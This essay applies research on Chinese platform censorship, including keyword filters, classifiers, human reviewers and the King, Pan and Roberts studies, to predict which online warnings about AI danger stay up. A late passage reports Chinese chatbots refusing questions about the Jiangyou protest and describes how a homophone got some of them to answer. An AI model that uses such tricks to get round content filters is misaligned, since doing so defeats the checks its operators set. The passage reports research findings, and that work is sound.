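# What research on Chinese censorship predicts about online warnings of AI danger

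## How posts are removed in China, and five kinds of AI warning

In China, regulators set broad prohibitions on what people can post online and send instructions about particular events, while private companies such as Weibo, Tencent and ByteDance do most of the deleting on their own platforms. Political scientists have studied this censorship for more than a decade, chiefly by recording which posts about protests, scandals and disasters disappear. People on the same platforms also warn that artificial intelligence will take their jobs, that it will arm a rival country, or that it may one day escape human control. The research on censorship gives grounds for predicting which of these warnings will stay up.

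### Who controls online speech

Much of what ordinary users in China write never reaches the Great Firewall, the barrier between Chinese and foreign networks and the best-known part of the censorship system. In *Service-Level Censorship*, an investigation for ChinaFile, Batke and Edelson point out that WeChat messages and Weibo posts stay on the domestic network, where the companies themselves do the censoring.

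The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media policy, places directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. The CAC's local branches do much of the routine enforcement. In 2025 they summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for interviews, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). Changsha alone accounted for 259 interviews and 15 penalised companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*. These totals overstate the policing of posts because they include data-protection cases, but they suggest that a summons is usually enough without a warning or fine.

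Companies obey because they are liable for what their users write. The main statute is the Cybersecurity Law, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated into English as *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Under Article 26, a platform must obtain each user's real identity. Under Article 49, a platform that finds banned information must stop its transmission, delete it or take similar measures, keep a record and report the matter to the authorities. Article 13 bans a wide range of speech: inciting subversion, damaging national unity, harming the nation's "security, reputation, or interests", and fabricating false information that disrupts economic or social order. Nothing on that list concerns AI, but an official could treat an alarming forecast as false information that disrupts social order.

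China's legislature raised the fines in an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026, as the Library of Congress (2026) reported in *China*. A platform that fails to remove banned content now faces a fine of at least 50,000 yuan, and up to 10 million (about 1.5 million US dollars) if the consequences are exceptionally severe. Regulators can also close the site or revoke its licence, and the managers responsible pay fines too.

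Regulators send companies orders about particular cases, but not a master list of forbidden words. China Digital Times, on its page *Cyberspace Administration of China*, describes a leak of 718 content instructions that the video platform LeTV received between March 2017 and March 2020, roughly two every three days. In August 2023, Batke and Edelson report, authorities told platforms to remove everything about a band called Slap, including its lyrics and merchandise, but to leave up content that criticised the band. For most material, each company draws up its own blocklist, and the lists vary between companies. Batke and Edelson suggest that regulators do not issue a complete list because it would excuse any platform that left up something missing from it. Without one, a nervous company removes whatever seems close to forbidden.

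Platforms also have a reason to leave posts up, since lively posts keep users on the site. The computational social scientist Blake Miller, whose work Batke and Edelson cite, examined censored posts and internal chat logs from Weibo and found that platforms sometimes disobey directives when compliance would reduce engagement. The CAC evidently suspects this. In 2020 it hired a state research institute to build a system that would post banned material on commercial platforms and test how they responded. An outside observer usually cannot tell whether a single deletion reflects a government order, a company's caution or an ordinary commercial rule, such as a ban on advertising a rival.

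### One post, step by step

In this hypothetical example, a user writes that driverless taxis are ruining the drivers in her city. The steps below combine what several companies and their employees have described, and any one platform may skip some steps or use a different order.

Software first compares her text with the company's keyword lists. Some terms are enough to block a post on their own, while others count only in combination. A censor at a large search engine gave an interviewer the example of "concentration camp", which is allowed unless "Xinjiang" appears beside it. By the same logic, a post containing "taxi" would pass, but one containing both "taxi" and "strike" might not. Users once evaded these filters with homophones, which are common in Chinese. As late as 2015, posts that used them stayed up three times longer than similar posts that didn't. By 2021, Baidu and Tencent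 were checking for homophones as well.

Next, a program called a classifier estimates from past examples how likely a post is to break a rule. Baidu sells one to other firms. It blocks the post, slows its spread or puts it in a queue, depending on the probability, according to *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Tencent's version also keeps a risk score for each user, so that someone with earlier violations is treated more harshly.

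Doubtful posts go to human reviewers. The search-engine censor said that frontline reviewers inspect more than 10,000 items a day, and that the second-line reviewers who check their work get through about 50,000. Reviewing 10,000 items in an eight-hour shift leaves less than three seconds for each, so a frontline reviewer has little time to think about an unfamiliar argument about AI.

If the reviewer decides against the post, the platform can delete it or limit who sees it. Since 2012 Weibo has "camouflaged" some posts, so that a post still looks published to its author but nobody else can see it. In 2016 WeChat stopped notifying users when it censored messages. A platform can also leave a post up but rank it lower in search results, place it deep in a comment thread or show it only to a restricted audience. Douyin, ByteDance's short-video service, does this screening before its software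 recommends any video widely.

A post that passes every check can still disappear later. Compliance staff watch dashboards for sudden rises in sensitive topics, and when they see one they may throttle the author's posting, delete a cluster of related posts or close her account. Some platforms also appear to hide everything an account publishes, though Batke and Edelson caution that nobody has documented this rigorously. Companies also report certain users to the government. In a 2021 study that Batke and Edelson quote, Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller found that the author's influence and the number of people reposting mattered more than the subject in deciding whom companies reported. Companies may therefore treat a celebrity's warning about AI differently from the same warning by an unknown user.

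### What AI tools add, and where they fail

Automatic filtering is old, but the tools have improved. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, draws on other people's research to describe the change in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He writes that software can scan text, photographs and video in real time, so platforms can stop a post before it circulates and apply new government instructions sooner.

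His main example dates from September 2025, when a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion spiked on Chinese platforms, and censors then suppressed it. One WeChat user reported that his joke to a colleague about "immortality" appeared on his desktop, disappeared from his phone and never reached the colleague. A keyword filter could have done this, so the episode is better evidence that censorship reaches private chat than that the technology is new. A leaked dataset is better evidence of new technology. It holds 133,000 pieces of content, with prompts that instruct a language model to sort and rank sensitive material in 38 categories, from sport and culture to politics. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* notes that the dataset's exact origin is unknown.

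Law stresses that classifiers have too few examples to learn from. They learn from past posts, and people who fear punishment do not write the posts they would need. Scholars call this the authoritarian data problem. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested it on 10 million Weibo posts, which he scored with a real sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese company, according to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that accuracy falls as repression rises, most of all during political crises, and that more data does not easily fix the problem.

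Farrell writes that the model improved significantly when Yang added uncensored posts by Chinese-language Twitter users. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) likewise describes data from democracies as valuable to repressive systems. Law is more doubtful that foreign posts help, because the coded speech of Weibo and WeChat may look nothing like what people write on foreign sites. Both views could be right if foreign posts improve a censor's model without closing the gap. Users inside China keep inventing puns and euphemisms, and in late 2022 protesters against Covid controls held up blank sheets of paper, so censors had no words to match.

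Better data would not solve every problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will catch most of the ten and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Their example concerns people, but the arithmetic is the same for posts. Officials can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging, but they will then miss more of what they are looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a cycle in which officials tighten controls around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosen them.

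So censorship still relies on human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements for content censors and found that employers still asked for "political acumen" and a strong sense for news. The search-engine censor said that machines could handle only obvious content.

None of this research tested AI warnings, so what it implies for them is an inference. If censors have deleted few posts about runaway AI, a classifier has few examples to learn from and will probably pass an unfamiliar argument, unless the post shares words with posts censors already delete, such as those that discuss strikes or name leaders. That advantage would end once someone added the relevant words to a keyword list.

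### The double meaning of "AI safety"

Two terms recur in these warnings. Superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

In English, work to prevent such a situation is called "AI safety". Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, and an official text on AI *anquan* may be about runaway machines, data theft, or protecting the Party from what a chatbot might write. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as a sign that developers in China and abroad agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. The China Media Project is sceptical. Ten of the signatories had also contributed to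 a standard that the CAC released in March 2025, which requires developers to test their models against 31 risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity and social stability. According to sample test questions that accompanied the standard, a model should treat Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity.

Chinese documents on AI safety differ in the harms they list, so a reader has to check each one. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI safety in China serves the state and not the individual, which is too sweeping as a guide to any one document. The China Media Project grants that some of the 31 risks match international practice, and Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, argues that Chinese policy papers have begun to take up existential risks.

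The ambiguity of *anquan* may help someone posting a warning. AI *anquan* is an approved subject, and Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. An author who writes that AI must be *anquan* is repeating official language, whatever she means by the word.

### Five kinds of warning

People who warn about AI differ in whom they blame and what they ask of readers. The categories in this table were created for this reference and are not terms that regulators or censorship researchers use. The sample posts are invented.

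| Kind | Definition | Invented post |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract warning | A claim that advanced AI may escape control or harm humanity, naming no Chinese actor and asking for no action | "Once a machine is cleverer than all of us together, we may not be able to switch it off." |
| Geopolitical warning | A warning that casts China or the Communist Party as a dangerous party in an AI race | "If the Communist Party gets superintelligence first, no other country will be safe from it." |
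| Grievance warning | A warning about harm to an identifiable group in China | "My father has driven a taxi for twenty years, and since the driverless cars came he takes home half of what he did." |
| Policy critique | A warning that blames a Chinese government policy or official for an AI danger | "The Cyberspace Administration tests chatbots for obedience and never asks whether anyone can control them." |
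| Call to act | A warning that asks readers to gather, strike, petition together or join an organisation | "Drivers, meet outside the transport bureau at nine on Monday and demand an end to the driverless fleet." |

Real posts will often combine these kinds of warning. For example, the taxi driver's child turns a grievance into a policy critique by naming the officials who licensed the cars, and into a call to act by adding a time and a place.

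Chinese platforms have carried at least some of this talk. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao, 2022) summarises an analysis of a large sample of posts from WeChat public accounts and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Authors on WeChat, mostly from universities, the media and industry, wrote about responsibility, privacy and bias. Zhihu's authors, mostly members of the general public, worried more about the future of humanity, and also about employment and inequality. The sample includes only posts that were still up when it was collected, so it cannot show how many others censors had already removed.

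Which of the five kinds of warning stay online depends on what censors look for, and researchers disagree about that. Some think censors target posts with collective action potential, meaning posts likely to bring people together offline. Others think they target criticism of the state. Censors can also leave a post up but make it slow or difficult to reach (friction), or crowd it out with other content (flooding). The claim to test is that abstract warnings survive while policy critique and calls to act do not. The two theories make the same predictions about abstract warnings and calls to act, but different ones about policy critique.

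## Collective action potential: why calls to gather are removed

Posts about Chinese protests usually criticise an official or a policy as well, so the deletion of one fits both the theory that censors target criticism (the state-critique theory) and the theory that they target gatherings. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, looked for posts that would separate the two theories. If censors target criticism, they should delete an attack on the one-child policy and leave up a post that takes the government's side during a riot. If they target gatherings, they should do the reverse.

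### Copying posts before censors removed them

The three researchers, all then at Harvard, had to copy posts before censors deleted them. In the first half of 2011, their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, then kept returning to each address to see whether the post was still there. The researchers could tell a deletion from a broken link because the sites replaced deleted posts with a notice, sometimes with cartoons of Jingjing and Chacha, the internet police's mascots. The software had to be quick because censors did most of their deleting within 24 hours, as the team found when it followed three subjects in near real time, including a subway crash in Shanghai.

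The team chose 85 topics in advance and rated how sensitive they expected each to be. For example, they rated the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei high, the one-child policy medium and a popular online game low. Over six months they collected 3,674,698 posts matching the topics' keywords from blogs and discussion forums, and drew 127,283 of them at random for closer analysis. Later collections brought the total above 11 million. The team left out Weibo and similar services because their short posts give writers less room to express themselves.

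A topic's sensitivity was a poor guide to whether censors deleted posts about it. They removed 24 per cent of posts on topics of high sensitivity, 17 per cent on topics of medium sensitivity and 16 per cent on topics of low sensitivity. If they had judged posts by topic alone, posts about an online game should have survived far more often than posts about a dissident.

### Volume bursts and censorship magnitude

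Online discussion of most topics is quiet for weeks and then jumps when something happens. The researchers call these jumps volume bursts. To find them, they counted the daily posts on each topic and picked out the days that had far more posts than the rest. Their statistical method gave almost the same results as a simpler rule, which counts any period more than three standard deviations above the rest of the six months as a burst (a standard deviation measures how much the daily counts usually vary). They found 87 bursts in 67 of the 85 topics and read the posts in each burst to identify the event behind it.

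They then put each event into one of five categories: collective action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy, and other news. Collective action, in their definition, means more than one person pursuing a goal under the control or at the prompting of someone other than the government. That is too loose for sorting events, so they counted an event as having collective action potential only if it met at least one of three conditions:

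- it involved a protest or an organised crowd outside the internet;
- it concerned people who had organised or incited collective action on the ground before;
- it concerned nationalism, or nationalist feeling, of a kind that had led to protest or collective action before.

None of these conditions depends on what a post says about the government. Two people familiar with Chinese politics applied the rules separately and agreed on 86 of the 87 events. They disagreed about an incident in which students threw shoes and eggs at Fang Binxing, the architect of the Great Firewall. The incident was both a group action and an attack on a censor.

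For each burst the researchers calculated what they call censorship magnitude:

**censorship magnitude = percentage of posts removed inside the burst − percentage of posts removed outside all bursts on the same topic**

Suppose censors normally remove 5 per cent of posts on a topic but 35 per cent during a burst. The magnitude is then 30 percentage points. Subtracting the normal rate leaves the extra effort that censors put into one event. This is a demanding measure, because during a burst censors have more posts to read in less time.

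The average magnitude was 27 points for events with collective action potential, −1 for policy and −4 for other news. Censors deleted about the same share of posts as usual when people suddenly began talking about a government policy, but a far larger share when they began talking about a protest. The share rose to some degree for every collective action event in the study.

The everyday deletion rate is less certain. The paper gives 3 to 5 per cent as the typical rate outside bursts and about 13 per cent as the average for all posts. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, which reports a talk by King, puts the everyday rate at 10 to 15 per cent. The differences between categories are large enough to hold at any of these rates, but an unremarkable post's risk of deletion could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 per cent.

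Pornography and criticism of the censors are the theory's two exceptions. Censors deleted posts on both subjects heavily throughout the six months, and King and colleagues report that the share deleted did not rise during bursts. A magnitude near zero can therefore mean either that censors mostly leave a topic alone or that they delete it heavily all the time, and we need the underlying rates to tell which. For policy and news, those rates were low. The category of censors included any organisation or firm with control over censorship. The CAC now regulates chatbots as well as speech, so a complaint about its AI rules is also criticism of a censor.

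### Posts for and against the state

Censorship magnitude shows which events attract deletion, but not whether censors treat critics and supporters differently within an event. To find that out, the researchers needed to know what share of critical posts and what share of supportive posts censors had removed.

They read and labelled a small number of posts by hand and then used a statistical program to estimate how common each kind was among the removed posts and, separately, among the surviving ones. Bayes' theorem turns those estimates into the number they wanted:

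**P(removed | critical) = P(critical | removed) × P(removed) ÷ [P(critical | removed) × P(removed) + P(critical | kept) × P(kept)]**

Suppose censors removed half of the posts in a burst, and critical posts made up 30 per cent of those removed and 10 per cent of those kept. Removed critical posts would then be 15 per cent of all posts (0.3 × 0.5), and surviving critical posts would be 5 per cent (0.1 × 0.5). Censors would therefore have removed 75 per cent of the critical posts (0.15 / 0.20).

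The team applied this to three collective action events: the arrest of Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia after a coal truck killed a herder, and bombings in Fuzhou over housing demolitions. They compared these with three subjects that had no collective action potential: the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices. The table compares the results with each theory's predictions.

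| Post | State-critique theory | Collective action theory | Share removed, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises the state, about a collective action event | Removed | Removed | About 80% |
| Supports the state, about a collective action event | Left up | Removed | About 80% |
| Criticises the state, about policy or prices | Removed | Left up | About 10% |
| Supports the state, about policy or prices | Left up | Left up | About 10% |

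The theories disagree on the middle two rows, and both rows support the collective action theory. A random sample of posts from all the bursts showed the same pattern.

The 80 per cent figure is compatible with an average magnitude of 27 points because the two measure different things. The 80 per cent comes from three events that clearly fitted the definition, while the 27 points average over every collective action event, including some weak ones. The researchers also collected posts by keyword, so a burst about riots in the town of Zengcheng could include posts about Zengcheng's lychee harvest. When they read the posts that had survived in such bursts, nearly all were irrelevant in this way. Irrelevant posts lower the magnitude, but the comparison of critics and supporters leaves them out.

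Censors removed even some posts that took the government's side when they discussed events that had brought people onto the streets or might do so. One condemned Qian Mingqi, the Fuzhou bomber, and claimed that compensation for demolished homes had risen faster than inflation. Another repeated a county propaganda department's bribery allegations against Ran Jianxin, a local official whose death in police custody had set off protests.

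Meanwhile, censors left up a tirade that called the city government of Yulin, in Shaanxi province, "shameless with greed" and said its officials all kept mistresses. They left up another post that called the one-child policy brutal and said farmers hated it more than any other policy. They even left up a post that brought up Tiananmen and dismissed democracy within the Party as an excuse for one-party rule.

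Some of the heaviest deletion had nothing to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, a false rumour spread through Zhejiang province that the iodine in salt protects people from radiation, and crowds rushed to buy it. Censors removed large numbers of posts about the rumour. King and colleagues take this as evidence that censors react to any crowd the government did not organise. The official ban on false information that disrupts social order would also explain the deletions, but not why censors deleted the rumour much more often on local websites than on national ones. The case of Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner in Wenzhou, is stronger evidence. The central government supported him, yet censors removed every post on a local site that backed his environmental lottery. King and colleagues think this was probably because he had once founded a group with more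 than 400 members.

### The 2014 experiment

The team's software could only find posts that had already appeared online, so the 2011 data left out any that were stopped earlier. Many sites hold some posts for checking before anyone can see them. If this automatic check was blocking criticism of the government, the study would have missed it.

King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, dealt with this by creating their own posts. They opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese sites, including the top blogging services and the three largest microblogs, Weibo among them. The government ran 20 of the sites, state-owned enterprises 25 and private firms 55. In three rounds between April and July 2013, the researchers submitted 1,200 unique posts, each 100 to 200 characters long. Chinese-speaking research assistants wrote the posts and modeled them on real ones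 so they wouldn't stand out.

In each round the team looked for protests and other collective action events then in the news, and for government policies that people were discussing just as widely. They found four suitable collective action events:

- the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had set herself on fire in protest, which drew demonstrators;
- a revolt in Panxu, a village in Fujian province, over farmland taken for a golf course;
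- a music album that Ai Weiwei released about his imprisonment;
- a clash between Uyghur protesters and police in Xinjiang in which 24 people died.

The album shows how far the definition reaches. Nobody was protesting about it, but it counted because Ai had organised people before.

Each account submitted two posts. One set of accounts supported the government on a collective action event and criticised it on a policy, and the other set did the opposite. Each account's pair of posts, their order and the events they covered were chosen at random. The same assistants wrote for every condition and used the same keywords, so a difference in removal rates could not come from an author's style or from a single forbidden word. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the 2011 data, in which protest posts might have differed from policy posts in unmeasured ways.

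Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of removal by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made almost no difference. Across the twelve events, the estimated difference was slightly positive in six and slightly negative in six, and only one estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The automatic checks were clumsy. Sixty-six of the 100 sites held at least some posts for review, and they held 40 per cent of everything the team submitted. Of the posts they held, 63 per cent never appeared, which is about a quarter of all submissions. Yet this stage explained almost none of the difference between protest posts and policy posts. Human censors made the decisions that followed the theory. The software matched words such as "government", "masses", "corruption" and "go on the streets", which supporters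 of the government use as often as its critics do. On some subjects it held more praise than criticism, because people praising an anti-corruption drive often used the word "corruption".

King and colleagues call automatic review largely ineffective, and it did work poorly for finding protests. But it still mattered a good deal to people writing posts, because it stopped many harmless ones. Government-run sites held back the largest share of posts. The researchers' explanation is that a government employee who lets a dangerous post through can be fired immediately, whereas the government usually cannot directly fire a private firm's employee.

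To learn how the tools worked, the team also set up their own Chinese social media site, which only they could use, and asked the software company's support staff how to avoid trouble with the authorities. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, the team estimated that Chinese internet firms employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, not counting those in government.

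They also tested cases just outside the definition. In May 2013 Ye Haiyan, a women's rights campaigner, stood outside a school whose principal had taken six pupils to a hotel, holding a sign that told him to get a room with her instead. Her protest went viral, and people posted photographs of themselves with the same sign.

Posts about this online campaign were no more likely to be removed than posts about policy. The same was true of posts about Hong Kong's annual democracy march that July, which took place outside the mainland. These are only two events, but they suggest that in 2013 censors watched for crowds on mainland streets and paid less attention to campaigns that stayed online.

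Posts on politically sensitive subjects could also survive. In December 2013 Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant, and the visit set off a burst of posts about corruption, house prices and the lack of elections. The team collected 82,280 of them as they appeared. Censors removed 18 per cent of the posts that criticised Xi and 14 per cent of those that supported him, a gap within the margin of error. In bursts about Tibet, Xinjiang and Ai Weiwei that did not involve any protest, they removed 12, 10 and 6 per cent of posts respectively.

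### The theory, premise by premise

The argument of the two studies has four parts:

1. China's leaders fear crowds they do not control more than they fear criticism.
2. Censors therefore decide by event. They ask whether people are discussing a gathering, or someone who has organised one, and do not try to judge whether each post might start a protest.
3. If the event qualifies, they remove posts about it whether the author attacks the government or defends it.
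4. If it does not qualify, they leave posts up however hostile they are, apart from pornography and criticism of the censors.

The claim that censors remove posts by the government's supporters and critics alike has the strongest evidence. Two different methods support it, including a randomised experiment. The main reservation is that the experiment covered only four collective action events.

The evidence that censors decide what to remove by event is good but less direct. The surviving posts in protest bursts were nearly all off topic, as one would expect if censors were removing everything about the event. Deciding by event is also far easier than guessing which of a thousand posts might lead people to gather. Two coders agreed on 86 of 87 events, but this shows only that the rule is easy to apply, not that Chinese censors apply it. The researchers say that people close to the censorship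 system confirmed their account, but those people are anonymous.

The researchers' treatment of the weak cases is also somewhat circular. Censors did little about a burst of posts about protests over ethnic stereotypes in the film *Kung Fu Panda 2*, and the researchers explain that these protests had little potential to grow. They are probably right, but they made that judgement after seeing the result. If used freely, the same explanation could explain away any protest that censors ignored.

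Leaders' fears are the hardest part to test, because deletions don't reveal motives. King and colleagues point out that local officials are evaluated partly on collective action in their areas, and cite an estimate of 180,000 "mass incidents" in China in 2010. They also suggest that leaders find criticism useful because it shows which local officials are making people angry. Other scholars think the government tolerates small protests for much the same reason. King and colleagues concede that they have no evidence that anyone wrote the rule down. It may have emerged from thousands of separate decisions.

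One finding does suggest that censors received direction from above, including advance notice of events. In the five days before police arrested Ai Weiwei in April 2011, the removal rate for posts about him rose to more than twice the expected 10 per cent, although nothing in the news pointed to an arrest. Censorship also rose before the demotion of Wang Lijun, the police chief whose flight to an American consulate brought down the politician Bo Xilai, and fell before a surprise agreement with Vietnam over the South China Sea. These patterns come from looking back at only three events, so they need confirmation.

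Later researchers have disputed the claim that censors leave other criticism alone. *Dilemma of Criticism*, for example, describes the collective action hypothesis as well supported but unable to explain the full range of censorship decisions. Both studies are also limited on this point because they could measure only what people dared to write. King and colleagues expect that the government cares most about the discussions they could not observe.

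Because censors decide by event, they can remove a post that contains no dangerous words. If someone writes that she hopes everyone gets home safely from a demonstration, censors will probably remove her post along with the others about it. A remark about driverless taxis that was allowed on Monday could be removed on Tuesday if drivers had gathered in between.

A call to gather that nobody has yet answered is likely to be removed, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about posts on a protest already under way. The 2011 analysis looked at events that people were already discussing in large numbers, and the 2013 posts commented on events that had already happened. The researchers explicitly do not claim that censors remove every post that could lead to a protest, since almost any complaint could. Still, censors who delete sympathetic remarks about a march would probably also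 delete an invitation to the next one. According to Harvard Magazine, King told his audience that even citizens' plans for a party to thank city officials would count as collective action. Phrases such as "go on the streets" also triggered automatic review.

### Does the pattern still hold?

Both studies are old. The first used data from the year before Xi became the Party's leader, and the second ran in the months after he became president. Nobody appears to have repeated either since 2020, and the real-name rule would now make it hard for a research team to open 200 accounts.

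A more recent example is the protest in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan province, where thousands of people demonstrated in August 2025 over a case of school bullying. According to CSIS's *Bullying Triggers Protests and Crackdown in China*, videos of three teenagers beating a 14-year-old girl began to circulate on 2 August. On 4 August the police announced a punishment that many residents thought was light, and a crowd joined the girl's parents outside the city hall. Thousands more came during the day. Around midnight riot police charged the crowd with batons, and had largely cleared the area by three in the morning.

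Censors moved almost as fast. They wiped videos and comments about the protests from social media, and by 5 August Weibo was blocking searches about the incident, according to the China Media Project. CSIS reports that only comments from state-affiliated accounts remained on the main platforms. China Digital Times described the censorship as unusually intense, according to a weekly brief from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC). The authorities also detained several people for sharing information about the protests.

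The China Media Project then asked Chinese chatbots, which did not exist when King and his colleagues did their research, about Jiangyou. Models from Zhipu and Moonshot refused to respond to the phrase "Jiangyou police". DeepSeek's model began to write about the protests, but then the whole answer disappeared from the screen. When asked about police beating people, Baidu's model gave a ready-made statement that the claim was inaccurate because police officers protect the public. The researchers got similar refusals when they asked about the bullying that had set off the protests.

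A homophone got around some of the censorship. "Jiangyou" sounds the same as the Chinese for "soy sauce", and when the researchers asked about the "soy sauce bullying incident", the models from Baidu and Moonshot gave some information about the Jiangyou case. ByteDance's chatbot also discussed the bullying but suggested changing the subject.

All this fits the idea that censors act against an event. People could share the bullying videos for about two days, and the sweeping deletions came once a crowd had gathered. The block also extended from the protest to the crime that caused it. But Jiangyou can't settle which theory is right, because most people posting about it were angry with the police and the local government, and censors who cared only about criticism would have deleted the same posts. Rumours that the attackers' parents were officials gave censors another motive, and the authorities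 punished two people for spreading them. A test of the theories would need data on what happened to posts by ordinary users who defended the police, and nobody seems to have counted those posts.

A larger study also lacks a comparison group of equally critical posts about something harmless. Christian Göbel, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, used 274,721 Weibo posts to reconstruct the four days of online dissent that followed a deadly fire in Urumqi in 2022 and preceded that year's blank-paper protests. According to HRIC's summary of his article in *The China Quarterly*, people were angrier about the authorities' response than about the fire, and they spread their criticism by attaching it to the hashtags and reposts of official accounts with huge followings. Censors soon erased it, which again shows fast removal around a moment that led to protest.

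The CAC's recent campaigns are harder to reconcile with the theory. According to a China Media Project timeline, since 2024 the CAC has run "special actions" against misleading travel content, viral drama videos and false information about companies and entrepreneurs, and in 2025 it announced a two-month campaign against negativity. Few of the targeted posts have any connection with a crowd, and they are neither pornography nor criticism of the censors.

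## Whether criticism of policy is removed as well

Scholars of authoritarian government long saw silencing critics as a main purpose of censorship. The state-critique theory applies this view to the Chinese internet, holding that complaints about leaders and policies weaken support for the Communist Party. King and colleagues rejected the theory because censors had removed only about 10 per cent of critical posts about policy and prices. Harvard Magazine reported King's conclusion without qualification, saying that the state permits words alone, "no matter how critical and vitriolic".

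The 10 per cent figure has several possible explanations. Censors may leave criticism of policy alone in general, only when the government has invited it, or only when the critic has few readers. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a critical post unrelated to a gathering.

| Who criticises, and when | Criticism is safe | Safe when invited | Safe from obscure speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
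| Unknown user, answering an official consultation | Stays up | Stays up | Stays up |
| Unknown user, uninvited | Stays up | At risk | Stays up |
| Well-known user, answering an official consultation | Stays up | Stays up | At risk |
| Well-known user, uninvited | Stays up | At risk | At risk |

All the explanations make the same prediction about posts in which an unknown user answers a consultation, so a study that contains many such posts cannot show which explanation is right.

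### Criticism the government asked for

Chinese ministries often publish draft policies online for public comment. *Is Consultation the New Normal?* (2017), which covers more than a hundred central ministries and provincial governments, reports that the practice became established under Hu Jintao and that Xi Jinping has championed it.

Public comments on proposed policies can be fierce. The Regulatory Review's *Citizen Feedback in Chinese Policymaking* (2013) describes the comments on a proposed health system reform. Opponents vastly outnumbered supporters, and most commenters drew on professional experience or research. One wrote that the plan cheated the public and that if officials didn't produce a better one, "we will be forced to use our power to make you bureaucrats pay".

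Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, argue that such consultations may have biased the 2013 result. A significant portion of the posts King's team sampled coincided with consultations, so the study mixed invited complaints with uninvited ones. If censors spare invited complaints, including them lowers the average removal rate and makes uninvited criticism look safer than it is. Gueorguiev and Malesky reanalysed King's aggregate data, studied censorship directives and ran what they call a statistically guided thought experiment. They concluded that "a more conservative version" of the collective action theory is warranted.

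Other scholars sometimes state this more strongly. *Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* (2023) summarises the argument as tolerance for invited criticism and none for the rest. King's own figures suggest that the truth is less stark. Suppose that censors removed no invited criticism at all, which is the assumption most favourable to the objection. Then:

**removal rate for uninvited criticism = overall removal rate ÷ share of criticism that was uninvited**

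If censors removed 10 per cent of critical posts overall but none that were invited, they would have removed 20 per cent of uninvited criticism if half of the critical posts were invited, and 40 per cent if three-quarters were. The rate would reach the 80 per cent that King's team found for posts about collective action only if seven-eighths were invited. Even posts that appeared during a consultation may have been unrelated to it. The objection could therefore mean that uninvited critics ran two or four times the risk that King reported, but criticism would be as risky as talk of a protest only under extreme assumptions.

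Defenders of the collective action theory can also cite criticism that officials probably did not invite. Censors left up the tirade about Yulin's officials and their mistresses, and in the burst of posts about Xi's steamed buns they removed critical posts only slightly more often than supportive ones. The 2014 experiment gives the theory's defenders less support because it did not compare policies that were open for comment with policies that were not, so it could not have detected a difference in how censors treated invited and uninvited criticism.

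Some draft policies concern censorship itself. In 2022 the CAC published a draft rule that would require platforms to review every user comment before it appeared. Li reported in the *South China Morning Post* that internet users worried the rule would further erode their limited freedom to speak. Responding to an official draft should have given people who said so online some protection, but they were also criticising a censor, which King's team found to be risky at any time. Li's report does not show how many of their posts stayed up.

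### What the critic attacks

*Dilemma of Criticism*, published in 2018, tested whether censors treat two kinds of criticism differently. Performance challenges are complaints about failures in public services. Political challenges question the Party's leading role, so only they attack one-party rule directly. The paper assumes that the regime wants to maximise popular support for that rule.

About 60 media professionals took part in the study's survey experiment. It used a conjoint design, in which participants judge items whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately. The participants tended to block political challenges and tolerate criticism of performance. They were far more likely to block an item that combined the two.

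The sample was small, and its members were answering a survey, not deleting posts for a platform. King's team also found at least one political challenge that had survived, a post that dismissed democracy within the Party as an excuse for one-party rule. Still, the distinction between criticism of performance and political challenges is useful for AI warnings. "The transport ministry licensed driverless taxis before anyone had tested them properly" criticises performance. "Nobody should trust superintelligence to a party that no one can vote out" is a political challenge, which the survey suggests is riskier.

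Officials can also guide critical news instead of banning it, by telling editors how to cover a subject. Qiuqing Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, studied 1,403 secret directives from the propaganda authorities and found that over the years they banned fewer reports and guided more, though not equally for all news. A critical report may therefore survive because its editors followed instructions, and its survival is weak evidence of how censors would treat an ordinary user who made the same point.

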